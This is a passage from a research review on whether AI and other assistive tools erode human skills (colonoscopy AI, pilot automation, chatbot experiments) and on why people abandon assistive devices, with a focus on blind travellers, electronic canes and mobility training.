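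*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for US veterans. Researchers compared 269 endoscopists at 42 randomly selected hospitals and clinics that had AI with 547 at 97 that did not. AI significantly raised detection. Doctors at sites without AI should not have had their skills weakened by it, so a weakened comparison group is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. The researchers did not switch the AI off afterwards, so the study provides little evidence about deskilling.

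### Later studies without a decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists in Norway, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori is also a senior author of the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which they could do without waiting for laboratory results. They classed doctors as inexperienced if they had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and as experienced if they had done more than 1,000.

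| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as at the start. In the unadjusted results, they seem to have kept over half of their gain, but this is because their patients in the last phase were different. Fewer of these patients had inflammatory bowel disease (15 per cent instead of 26), which went with fewer polyps in this study, and their median age was 61 instead of 56.

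The experienced doctors are more comparable to those in Poland. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the ends of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen to about 23 per cent or risen to about 31 per cent. The study therefore cannot rule out a loss of 5 percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

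The inexperienced doctors were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary experience during that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian ones had stopped. This would fit the explanation that doctors were making less effort, because a doctor who knows that the AI's boxes are gone for good has reason to search carefully again. The studies also used different measures. If the doctors in Poland had mainly missed tiny adenomas, a similar decline would not show up in the Norwegian study, which counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more.

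In a Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years while they worked both with and without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, reports that unaided detection did not decline in more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25 per cent improved, while the others stayed about the same. The study took place at one centre, and its team included developers of the AI. Doctors could also have improved over three years for unrelated reasons.

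Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients without AI and 0.7 per cent with it. They suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough for doctors to see without the AI marking them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed.

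The reply is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence against deskilling. If the matching missed differences between the groups, it may also have missed a change over the three years in the mix of patients who had an unaided colonoscopy. The detection rate could then have stayed steady despite a small decline in skill.

### Pilots' hands and pilots' attention

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists. Flying by hand means using the controls to keep the aircraft at the right height, speed and angle. A pilot must also know where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether an instrument has failed. The autopilot and its map display can take over much of both jobs, but the two sets of skills do not seem to fade equally.

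In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Margondai and colleagues call this aviation research the best-established template for how automation affects skill.

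However, hand control can also weaken. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can fly an acceptable approach and still be less precise than a colleague with more recent practice. Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of using automation, so differences between the pilots may explain part of the results.

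In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for instance when workload is low, and to include manual flying in training. The European Union's aviation safety agency issued similar advice the same year.

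Casner's pilots had the most trouble working out their position and planning the next step. Flying by hand with the map still on may do little for these skills, so pilots would need to practise them too. If the same pattern holds for blind travellers, years of following spoken directions should weaken their ability to stay oriented more than their cane technique.

### Taking AI away after a few minutes

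Experiments can assign AI to people at random, which the studies of deskilling in doctors and pilots did not do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with adults recruited online. Some participants solved a series of problems with a chatbot based on GPT-5, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The table shows the average share of these problems that participants solved and the share they skipped.

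| Task and number of people | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The rule helped remove 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

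The reading experiment also included a test beforehand. People read five passages with or without AI, then three more alone. These adults had been reading for decades and could not have lost the skill in 15 minutes, so much of the 13-point gap between the groups seems to reflect effort. People who had used AI solved about 83 per cent of the questions they did not skip, compared with about 90 per cent for the others, so skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap. In this experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as skipped, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

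Participants could easily give up, because wrong answers carried no penalty and did not affect their pay. A blind pedestrian at a kerb has much stronger reasons to concentrate when a device fails. The people who had worked alone had also just practised on five passages, so part of the gap may reflect their improvement rather than a loss in the other group.

How well people perform without the chatbot seems to depend on how they used it. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of those who had the chatbot said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who mainly asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the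 start.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work begins to feel slow. They also think that people who seldom struggle through a problem alone don't learn what they can do. Both ideas could apply to a traveller who is used to asking an app where the door is, although nobody in these experiments was moving around or using natural cues.

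### Learning with help and then working without it

Other experiments gave people something new to learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, and then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object and deducted part of a point from the participant's score. The researchers varied the deduction to see whether a smaller one led people to use more help.

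All three groups got better at the puzzles. The number of correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The difference between the group without AI and the group with cheap help could well be due to chance. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. People who had received cheap help had apparently learned to solve the puzzles, but less fluently.

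After controlling for people's initial ability and how long they worked on each puzzle before asking for help, Wu and colleagues found that the number of requests did not predict how much people improved. People who spent more of their time working alone improved more. This suggests that trying before asking may be better, but people who were keener to learn may also have been more willing to wait.

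Wu and colleagues also predicted each person's final performance from how they had done in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and slightly too low for those who had not, so a trainer who watched only the assisted work would have overestimated what the AI users could do alone.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Shen and Tamkin, at the AI company Anthropic, ran with 52 software engineers. All of them did a basic coding task with access to instructions and the web, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code.

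These engineers already knew how to program, but the quiz tested what they had learned from the task. The result shows that they learned less with AI, not that they became worse programmers. The logic puzzles also tested learning, since people started with little experience of them and improved throughout. Only Liu and colleagues took AI away from people using a skill most of them already had, and even there people could relearn some school arithmetic while working on the fractions.

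The two kinds of result apply to blind travellers at different stages. Someone who is losing their sight and learning to use a cane is like the engineers, because help could replace the practice that builds the skill. An experienced traveller who buys a device is more like the Polish endoscopists.

### From minutes of use to years

All these experiments lasted between a few minutes and about an hour, and the tests came straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last even until the next day. It could build up with daily use, as people get less practice and come to expect instant help, or fade as they get used to switching between working with and without AI. A loss measured after ten minutes can't be scaled up to a year of use, because the short experiments mostly measure effort and missed learning, whereas years of use could also cause forgetting.

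The clearest example of forgetting after long use comes from a 2018 study of accountants by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, which Lenharo describes. The accountants had used automated accounting software continuously for more than a decade, and when they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software was not AI, and the tasks required knowledge of procedures more than perception. The software had also taken over those tasks completely, while the Polish doctors still examined nearly half of their patients without AI.

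Longer experience with other tools is more reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second finding may partly reflect people giving up technology as their cognition declines. Neither result shows whether a particular perceptual skill survives when a machine takes it over, and teachers normally still make pupils with calculators learn arithmetic.

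The amount of unaided practice someone still gets may therefore matter more than how many years they have owned a device. A cane user with an alarm for low branches still checks the ground at every step, so the alarm removes little practice. Someone who lets an app choose every route for ten years may rarely have to plan one. That traveller is more like the accountants than like the people who used a chatbot for ten minutes.

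## Why people stop using assistive devices

Some people go back to practising their skills unaided because they stop using the device. In *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*, Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 American adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen, obtained and used their devices. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3 per cent of their devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than any other kind, and they were most likely to stop using a device during the first year or after more than five years.

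People were more likely to give up a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it had been easy to obtain, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. People may give up easily obtained devices more often because they never checked whether the devices suited them. "Poor performance" could cover a device that kept failing as well as one that worked as designed but did less for its owner than a white cane.

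### Why the 1993 rate does not fit AI assistants

Phillips and Zhao's 1993 survey came long before smartphones, and the mobility aids that people gave up most were wheelchairs and canes. An AI assistant is often a free app on a phone the user already has. If devices that are easy to obtain are also easy to give up, the rate for apps could be well above the survey's 29.3 per cent. But an app, unlike a wheelchair, can improve every few months, which may keep people using it. The survey is too old to show which effect is larger.

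The survey also counted only complete abandonment. Such a count would leave out a blind person who uses an AI assistant every day to read their post but has rejected it for travel.

*From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) counts a device as abandoned when its user stops using it or replaces it with a different type of device. By that definition, a blind person who swaps a talking colour detector for a phone app has abandoned the detector. *Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) uses the same example but calls it a "good" type of abandonment, because the person has found something better. AI apps that replace older gadgets will therefore raise the abandonment rate for those gadgets, even if everyone is better off.

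### Counting devices or counting people

The 29.3 per cent abandonment rate is a share of devices, so it does not mean that three in ten people quit. Suppose ten people have three devices each and give up nine of the 30, which is 30 per cent of devices. If three people gave up all their devices, 30 per cent of people abandoned at least one, but if nine people gave up one each, the figure is 90 per cent.

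*An Actor-Network Approach for Reducing Abandonment of Prescribed Assistive Technology* (Hannifin, 2020) lists that figure beside two others. One comes from Federici and colleagues, who found in 2016 that 17.9 per cent of surveyed users of Italy's national health service had abandoned devices. This is a share of people, not devices, so it does not show that Italians keep their devices longer than Americans do.

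The other figure, 38 per cent, comes from *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, a 1999 survey of 53 American students by Riemer-Reiss and Wacker. It is the number of devices the students had abandoned, 51, divided by the number they had experience of, 134. But the 134 do not seem to include the abandoned devices, because the students reported using four wheelchairs and having given up six. If all 134 were still in use, the students had owned 185 devices and abandoned 28 per cent of them. Only a fifth of the students whom the researchers could contact took part, so even 28 per cent may not be typical of the college.

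### The 78 per cent quoted for hearing aids

Hearing aids have a reputation for going unused, and researchers often quote an abandonment rate of "up to 78 per cent". Barak Ventura and colleagues call this rate contemporary and cite the 2005 edition of Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck*. Petrie and colleagues cite the 1996 edition and a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack, so the figure is at least 27 years old. None of the papers that repeat it, including *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies*, explains whom the original researchers studied, for how long, or what they counted as abandonment. "Up to" also means 78 per cent is the highest reported rate, not a typical one.

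Recent estimates are much lower. *Effects of auditory and socio-demographic variables on discontinuation of hearing aid use* followed older adults in Chile who had received hearing aids from the public health service. Of 355 people, 21.7 per cent had stopped using them. In *Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment*, about 18 per cent of 455 older adults had stopped using their hearing aids.

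The Chilean researchers also asked how often people wore their aids, so one can see how the rate changes with the definition of non-use.

| Who counts as a non-user | Share of the 355 people |
|---|---|
| Those who never wear the aid | 21.7% |
| Those who never or almost never wear it | 28.5% |
| Those who wear it on fewer than five days a week | 44.3% |

The length of follow-up makes a similar difference. In Chile, 1.31 people stopped for every 100 people using an aid per month. If that monthly rate stayed constant, the share who had stopped after t months would be

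share stopped = 1 − e^(−0.0131 × t)

This gives 15 per cent after a year and 33 per cent after 30 months. The study's figure of 21.7 per cent lies between the two because 30 months was the longest follow-up, and many people had owned their aids for less time. The peaks that Phillips and Zhao found in the first year and after five years suggest that real rates are seldom constant. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements*, a paper on equipment for older people's homes, puts the usual estimate for assistive devices at up to 30 per cent one year after delivery. The 29.3 per cent is close to this estimate but covers devices that people had owned for very different lengths of time.

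People who drop out of a study can affect its result more than either of these choices. *Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service* reports that 26 of 200 people, or 13 per cent, wore no hearing aid after a year. The researchers had selected 376 people, but 176 did not come for assessment. The true rate could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if all the missing people still wore their aids, to 54 per cent, if none did. It was probably above 13 per cent, because people who have stopped wearing their aids have little reason to attend an appointment about them.

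Even 54 per cent is well below the old figure of 78 per cent. That figure may have been accurate for the people it described, but hearing aids have improved a great deal since the 1990s, so it is a poor estimate for people who get them now.

### Customised devices, visual aids and AI glasses

A more recent abandonment rate of 37 per cent has begun to circulate through summaries such as one on the medical education site Omnicuris. It comes from *Investigating user satisfaction, usage characteristics, and early abandonment*, a March 2026 paper by Swisa and colleagues. They studied 27 young people with devices made or adapted for them, mostly to help with daily activities, sleep and moving around. Ten of the 27 stopped using their devices. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 56 per cent, which includes both the 1993 rate and one nearly twice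 as high. According to Omnicuris, those who were satisfied with the device and felt that it improved their lives were much less likely to stop.

For visual aids, Barak Ventura and colleagues cite older studies in which people abandoned between 17 and 50 per cent of optical devices. The best recent evidence they give is a 2018 study by Gobeille and colleagues, in which patients of a low-vision clinic had abandoned 17 per cent of their magnifiers, filters and similar aids after three months. That is encouraging, but Phillips and Zhao found that people were especially likely to quit during the first year, and three months is only part of it. A magnifier also enlarges what the user already sees, so the study is weak evidence about a device that talks while the user is listening for traffic.

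There is no reliable estimate of how many people stop using AI glasses. Barak Ventura and colleagues say that research on digital aids for blind and low-vision people is particularly scarce, and that claims about people abandoning AI tools are hypotheses that still need testing. They mention anecdotal evidence that people abandon apps at least as often as hearing aids, but the two studies they cite for this cover phone apps in general and apps for lifestyle and mental health. The comparison also relies on the 78 per cent figure for hearing aids. They report elsewhere that 87 per cent of blind and low-vision people are interested in AI assistants, but interest does not show how many would keep using them.

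Electronic travel aids are hardly better documented. Most experiments on them lasted an hour or two, which is long enough to measure walking speed but not to find out who still uses the device months later. Twelve of the 13 people tested by Pittet and colleagues said they would choose the NOA vest, but nobody has reported whether they did.

### When the old technique works better

An augmented cane might vibrate for a wall that its user can already hear and is about to touch with the tip. The alert gives the user no new information, and extra alerts slowed cane users in tests by Skovfoged and colleagues. The user could reasonably decide to leave the electronics at home. If many people quit for this reason, abandonment would be good evidence that devices interfere with existing skills.

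There is little direct evidence on why people stop using assistive devices. Barak Ventura and colleagues write that people typically abandon aids they can replace with a simpler strategy, such as searching by hand. They also list clumsy design and poor technical performance as reasons, but don't estimate how many people quit for each.

Individual accounts also tend to mix the reasons. In *Any experience with WeWALK?*, a discussion on a forum for blind users of Apple products, one person said they had tried a smart cane on several routes in early 2026 and found that it did nothing more than a classic cane. They also complained that it beeped when nothing was nearby and sometimes missed real obstacles. A perfect sensor might have satisfied this user, or it might have alerted them to even more things they already knew about. The people who preferred their own canes to the prototype that Texeira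 and colleagues tested had never owned the prototype, so their preference does not count as abandoning a device.

A device can disturb cane technique even when it gives no alerts. Daniel Kish, an echolocation teacher, told the American radio station WHYY in *Why is creating electronic canes for the blind so hard?* that added electronics make a cane heavier and change its balance. An ordinary cane may weigh half a pound, and a smart one more than twice that. Kish also finds the extra sounds and vibrations distracting. He is an expert on the skills involved but has long preferred training to gadgets, and his objections do not show how many owners have stopped using smart canes.

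Arm prostheses provide a closer parallel, because a person with one hand can become very skilled at using it together with the end of the other arm. In survey research published by Biddiss and Chau in 2007, many people who had given up a prosthesis felt they could do at least as much without it. A prosthesis also covers skin that the wearer could otherwise feel with, much as an earbud blocks sounds. But prostheses can be hot, heavy and uncomfortable, and people who stop wearing one for those reasons will also get better at managing without it. By the time a researcher asks, it may be hard to tell whether they gained that skill before or after they stopped.

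Research on hearing indirectly suggests that people keep a device when they have little to fall back on. Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids*, reviewed 21 studies of 12,696 people. They found that more severe hearing loss was one of the most common reasons for continuing to use an aid, and lack of perceived benefit was one of the most common reasons for rejecting it. Surgeons usually give cochlear implants to people whom ordinary hearing aids help little, and rates of non-use are very low. *Long-Term Non-Users of Transcutaneous Auditory Implants* reports a rate of 2.8 per cent at one clinic over three decades, excluding patients the clinic lost contact with. However, someone who has had surgery for a device has also committed far more to it than someone who bought a gadget.

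Many hearing-aid users also stop because of noise. In the study of 455 older adults, discomfort in noisy places was the most common reason for quitting, given by 34 people. That is over 40 per cent of those who quit, but only about 7 per cent of everyone in the study. The aid may have made it harder for these people to pick out sounds in noise, or the noise may just have been unpleasant. The list of reasons did not distinguish between the two.

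### Cost, stigma, fit, changed needs and breakdown

*Minor Resistance* describes a common framework, Marcia Scherer's Matching Person and Technology model, which attributes abandonment to a mismatch between the device, the person and the setting. This explanation is hard to dispute, but it covers both a painful strap and a pointless alert, and a designer needs to know which one made the person stop using the device.

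Cost can make people stop using a device that works perfectly. Barak Ventura and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of people with disabilities said they or their families were the main source of payment for their devices. These users may not be able to afford a new battery or a subscription, and insurers that see abandoned devices as a waste may refuse to fund the next one. Stigma, unlike cost, depends on who is watching, so someone who dislikes being stared at may use a device happily at home but never take it out.

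Poor fit and breakdown are usually easy to identify by asking the user. People in the hearing-aid studies had trouble adjusting the volume, found the aid uncomfortable, or had lost it. An audiologist can solve some of these problems in a single visit, but better alerts would not help with any of them.

Changed needs are harder to interpret, because a person's needs may change when they recover. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* traces the devices that ten people had used. Nine had used a standing frame in hospital, and none continued after going home. Some had recovered enough not to need it, and some found it too expensive or too bulky for the house. One still needed a frame but could not get one. A survey that asked only whether people still used the frame would not have distinguished between these reasons.

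A person with a progressive eye disease may lose too much sight to keep using a magnifier and switch to speech output. They stop using the magnifier because they need more help, not because their own technique is good enough.

### When the maker ends the product

Users may also lose a device that they wanted to keep. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, an audio beacon app, but kept Seeing AI, although both had strong support among blind users, according to Barak Ventura and colleagues. Some Soundscape users could move to successors such as VoiceVista. People with the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people a crude form of artificial vision, had no such choice. Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019, and the company's later financial trouble left users without dependable repairs. A user whose implant then fails may have to stop using it even if they preferred it to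 a cane.

Toyota spent nearly 300 million dollars on BLAID, a wearable aid intended to fill gaps left by canes, guide dogs and satellite navigation, then cancelled it before release. The project offers some evidence about the market for such devices but none about why people abandon them, because no customer ever had one.

A maker can also drive users away by changing a product without withdrawing it. *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* reports that some people stopped using a tool because updates made it harder to use. This is a particular risk with AI assistants, which can change overnight. A blind traveller who has learned when an app's answers are reliable may have to relearn this after an update, and may stop using the app instead. In a survey, this would look like the user's free choice, though the company's update prompted it.

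### What quitting can reveal about interference

When a person stops using a device because their cane works better, the device may have been redundant or harmful. An alert about a wall the user already knows about could be just a nuisance, or it could mask the echo from an open doorway just past the wall. The user may describe both experiences in the same words. Researchers can use interviews to choose which cues to investigate, but only a comparison of the same person's travel with and without the device can show whether it made them worse at detecting those cues.

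Memory is another difficulty because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, people often describe abandoning a device long after the event. Petrie's team developed a phone app that prompts users of wheelchairs, walkers and artificial legs seven times a day to report what they are doing and whether they are having problems with the device. A blind traveller answering similar questions might report that an announcement came just as they were listening for a gap in the traffic, a detail they would probably have forgotten by the time they quit. Usage logs could also show when the traveller switched the device off, but not why.

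Continued use doesn't prove that a device is harmless. People can fail to notice that a device interferes with their perception, as with the headphone wearers who heard outside sounds clearly but misjudged their direction. Deskilling could also make people less likely to stop using a device. If years of spoken directions weaken a traveller's ability to learn routes, travelling without the app becomes harder. A low abandonment rate could therefore mean that a device is excellent, that its users have come to depend on it, or both.

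Some people in the survey by Reed and colleagues took their hearing aids out for certain tasks. An owner of AI glasses might similarly keep them on in a supermarket but switch them off before every road crossing. Abandonment surveys would count this person as a continuing user, but asking why they switch the glasses off could reveal more about interference than asking someone else why they sold theirs.

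## Mobility training and learning to use an aid

A traveller who switches off AI glasses before a road crossing has to know how to cross without them. People usually learn this from an orientation and mobility instructor, who often works with one student at a time. *A Proposal of a Motion Measurement System to Support Visually Impaired People* describes such lessons as part of a rehabilitation programme that also teaches braille and how to make the most of any remaining sight.

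### From the corridor to the city centre

Lessons usually start indoors. The student learns to walk holding a guide's arm, to shield the face and body with a forearm, and to follow a wall with the back of the hand. Cane lessons begin in corridors and on stairs, then move to a quiet residential block, then to street crossings, and finally to busy junctions, buses and crowded shopping streets. The order varies with the student. Someone who has just lost their sight may need weeks of lessons indoors, while a person who grew up blind and has moved to a new city may only want to learn the route to work.

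On the street, the instructor stays close at first and drops back as the student improves. *Human click-based echolocation* (Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2021) describes supervision of this kind, in which instructors followed at arm's reach and asked questions such as "What made you stop walking?" When a student asked what was in front of them, the instructor sometimes told them to touch it and find out. The student then had to connect the sound with the object, a step they could have skipped if the instructor or an app had named it.

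Instructors also teach students what to do when they are lost. In a "drop-off" lesson, the instructor takes an advanced student to an undisclosed spot in a familiar area and asks them to find a particular place. The student might hear heavy traffic on the left, guess that it is the main road, and expect the pavement to slope down towards it. If the pavement is level, they have to guess again. An app that announced the street name would get the student there sooner, but they would not practise working out where they are, which is the purpose of the lesson.

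Instructors generally introduce electronic aids after the student can travel safely with a cane, because with most of these devices the student still needs the cane to detect kerbs and drop-offs. The student can also fall back on the cane when the device's battery runs out.

### Weak evidence for the training

Few trials have tested whether mobility training works. The Cochrane review *Orientation and mobility training for adults with low vision* (Virgili and Rubin, 2010) found only two, both small, that compared the training with physical exercise. One found no effect, but its participants scored highly before the training, so they had little room to improve. In the other, people who had the training tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both trials, volunteers gave the training, and the researchers assigned people to the two groups alternately instead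 of at random.

A later Dutch trial did randomly assign its participants, who were older adults with low vision learning to use an identification cane (a light cane that shows other people that its owner sees poorly). *Effects and feasibility of a standardised orientation and mobility training* (Zijlstra, van Rens and colleagues, 2009) describes the design, in which some participants took a new standardised course and the others took the regular one. Because both groups had lessons, the trial could show which course was better but not whether either was better than no training. *Usefulness and acceptability of a standardised orientation and mobility training* (Ballemans, Zijlstra and colleagues, 2012) assesses what participants and trainers thought of the two courses. Their opinions are a poor substitute for watching people travel, because a student can find a course useful and still veer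 at crossings.

Mobility training may still be useful, since a null result from a few dozen people is weak evidence. Hardly anyone would want to leave a newly blind person without lessons for the sake of a trial, but researchers could compare people who start lessons now with people already on a waiting list, and measure how well both groups cross streets. For now, the evidence for training is mainly what instructors see their students learn to do.

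### Does interference fade with practice?

Electronic aids slowed people down in some trials, and a common explanation is that the participants had barely learned to use them. This is plausible, because most of them had practised for less than two hours. Trials of two devices, the EyeCane and the Tom Pouce III, show how much practice time can vary.

The EyeCane is a torch-shaped, hand-held device that measures the distance to whatever the user points it at and signals that distance by vibration or sound. *Navigation Using Sensory Substitution in Real and Virtual Mazes*, a paper by its developers, says that new users can master it within five minutes. *Electronic Eye Cane Enhances Mobility for Blind*, a press release published by Disabled World in 2014, reports that people in an unfamiliar corridor touched the walls an average of 28.2 times with a white cane and three times with the EyeCane.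 But cane users often touch a wall deliberately to follow it, so the extra contacts do not show that people travelled less safely with the cane.

Bleau, Paré and colleagues (2021), in *Blindness and the Reliability of Downwards Sensors to Avoid Obstacles*, tested whether an EyeCane pointed at the ground could replace the white cane. After about 15 minutes of training, 19 blind people, all expert cane users, and ten blindfolded sighted people walked down a 21-metre corridor with six obstacles. Each person walked it 12 times, with a different layout each time, in random order. People blind from an early age took 155 seconds on average, those who had lost their sight later took 241 and the sighted group took 305. Even the fastest group covered only about 14 centimetres a second, although participants also had to identify the obstacles on the way.

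The main hazard was a step 15 centimetres high. The early-blind group hit 68 per cent of the steps, the late-blind group 80 per cent and the sighted group 78 per cent. More practice might not help much, because the step hardly changes the signal. If the user's hand is a metre above the floor, a step of that height shortens the distance the device measures by at most 15 per cent, whatever the angle. The user has to feel that difference while walking and sweeping the device. Nobody walked the course with a white cane, but white canes work well for finding steps.

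The Tom Pouce III is a white cane with infrared and laser sensors, which the user can set to reach between 2 and 12 metres ahead. It vibrates in the palm, more strongly for obstacles closer than 2 metres. In *Tom Pouce III, an Electronic White Cane for Blind People*, Dernayka, Amorim and colleagues (2021) tested 12 blind people who had each received 30 hours of training from a mobility specialist and had used the cane or its predecessors daily for 2 to 20 years.

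Participants walked a 25-metre path, 2.4 metres wide, with a wall on one side and coat racks hung with lab coats as obstacles. Anyone who got through within 45 seconds without touching anything moved on to a path with one more obstacle, up to eight. The test ended at the fifth contact. The researchers moved the obstacles for every attempt so that nobody could learn the course. On average, people managed 6.4 obstacles with the electronic cane and 1.6 with a plain one. They walked at about 0.9 metres per second with both.

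The difference in scores exaggerates the benefit, because a touch with the cane counted as a failure just as a touch with the body did. A plain cane finds obstacles by touching them. Dernayka and colleagues also worked out how well someone would do by luck. A rack 60 centimetres wide in the middle of the path leaves a 90-centimetre gap on each side. For a person 50 centimetres wide, the chance of getting past without contact is

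2 × (90 − 50) / (240 − 50) = 0.42

A person walking at random would score 2.1 on average, slightly more than these experienced travellers scored with a plain cane. The test therefore shows that the electronic cane lets people notice obstacles before contact, but it doesn't measure how often either cane would prevent an injury.

The equal speeds are better evidence that the slowdown can fade. Successful walkers faced more and more obstacles, so their walks with the electronic cane must have been harder on average, yet they went no slower. However, everyone had to average at least 0.56 metres per second to succeed within the 45-second limit. The researchers also recruited only people who had kept using the device for at least two years, and anyone it slowed badly would probably have given it up by then. The foundation that owns the manufacturer helped fund the work, though the manufacturer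 took no part.

The table compares these trials with two others. In one, Kreilinger and colleagues had people with severely limited vision use a vibrating aid in a maze.

| Trial | Practice | Compared with a white cane? | Could people learn the course? | Speed with the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleau and colleagues, EyeCane | About 15 minutes | No | Hardly, with 12 layouts | Very slow, with no comparison |
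| Pittet and colleagues, NOA | About 1 hour of reading and 45 minutes of practice | Yes | Partly, because they walked each layout there and back | Slower |
| Kreilinger and colleagues, vibrating aid | A week at home | No, only with no aid | No | About the same |
| Dernayka and colleagues, Tom Pouce III | 30 hours and at least two years of use | Yes | No | About the same |

The trials with more practice show less slowing, but they also used different devices, courses and people. In the trial by Pittet and colleagues, people walked faster on the way back than on the way out. They may have been getting used to the devices, or they may have remembered where the obstacles were. To tell which, researchers would have to test the same beginners with both canes, on new layouts, at the start and again after some months. Dernayka and colleagues expect beginners to need several months before using the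 device takes less of their attention, and they propose to study this.

Practice should help most with interpreting a signal. It is less likely to help a traveller hear a car behind a loud announcement, because the announcement covers the same frequencies however often the traveller has heard it. In masking experiments by Thaler's group, people who had echolocated for years were not significantly better than beginners at hearing echoes in noise. A company's promise that users will "get used to it" may therefore hold for vibrations in the hand but not for speech at a kerb.

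Practice can also change the skill itself. The Tom Pouce users swept the cane across little more than the width of their feet, instead of the width of their shoulders, and relied on the sensors to cover the rest. This alarmed some mobility specialists at first. Dernayka and colleagues argue that the narrower sweep is better with this device because the sensors protect the shoulders and a slower-moving beam finds doorways more reliably. But if travellers keep the narrow sweep when the electronics are off, their shoulders are unprotected.

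Dernayka and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have lost some skill with a plain cane, but they cannot tell because nobody tested the participants before they got the device. The participants could apparently still hear large surfaces, since none of them touched the wall when using the plain cane.

### Teaching adults to echolocate

A traveller can also gain range by learning to use natural cues better. Norman and colleagues taught click-based echolocation to 12 blind people aged 27 to 79 and 14 sighted people aged 21 to 71. The course had 20 sessions over ten weeks, each lasting two to three hours with breaks. Participants spent about half an hour of each session in corridors, gardens and streets, where everyone also carried a long cane, and the rest practising in a laboratory. The table gives averages for both groups together.

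| Task | First session | Later session |
|---|---|---|
| Telling which of two discs is larger (guessing gives 50%) | 54% | 79% (20th) |
| Telling which way a board is tilted (guessing gives 25%) | 38% | 69% (20th) |
| Getting through a virtual maze within three minutes | 62% | 94% (14th) |
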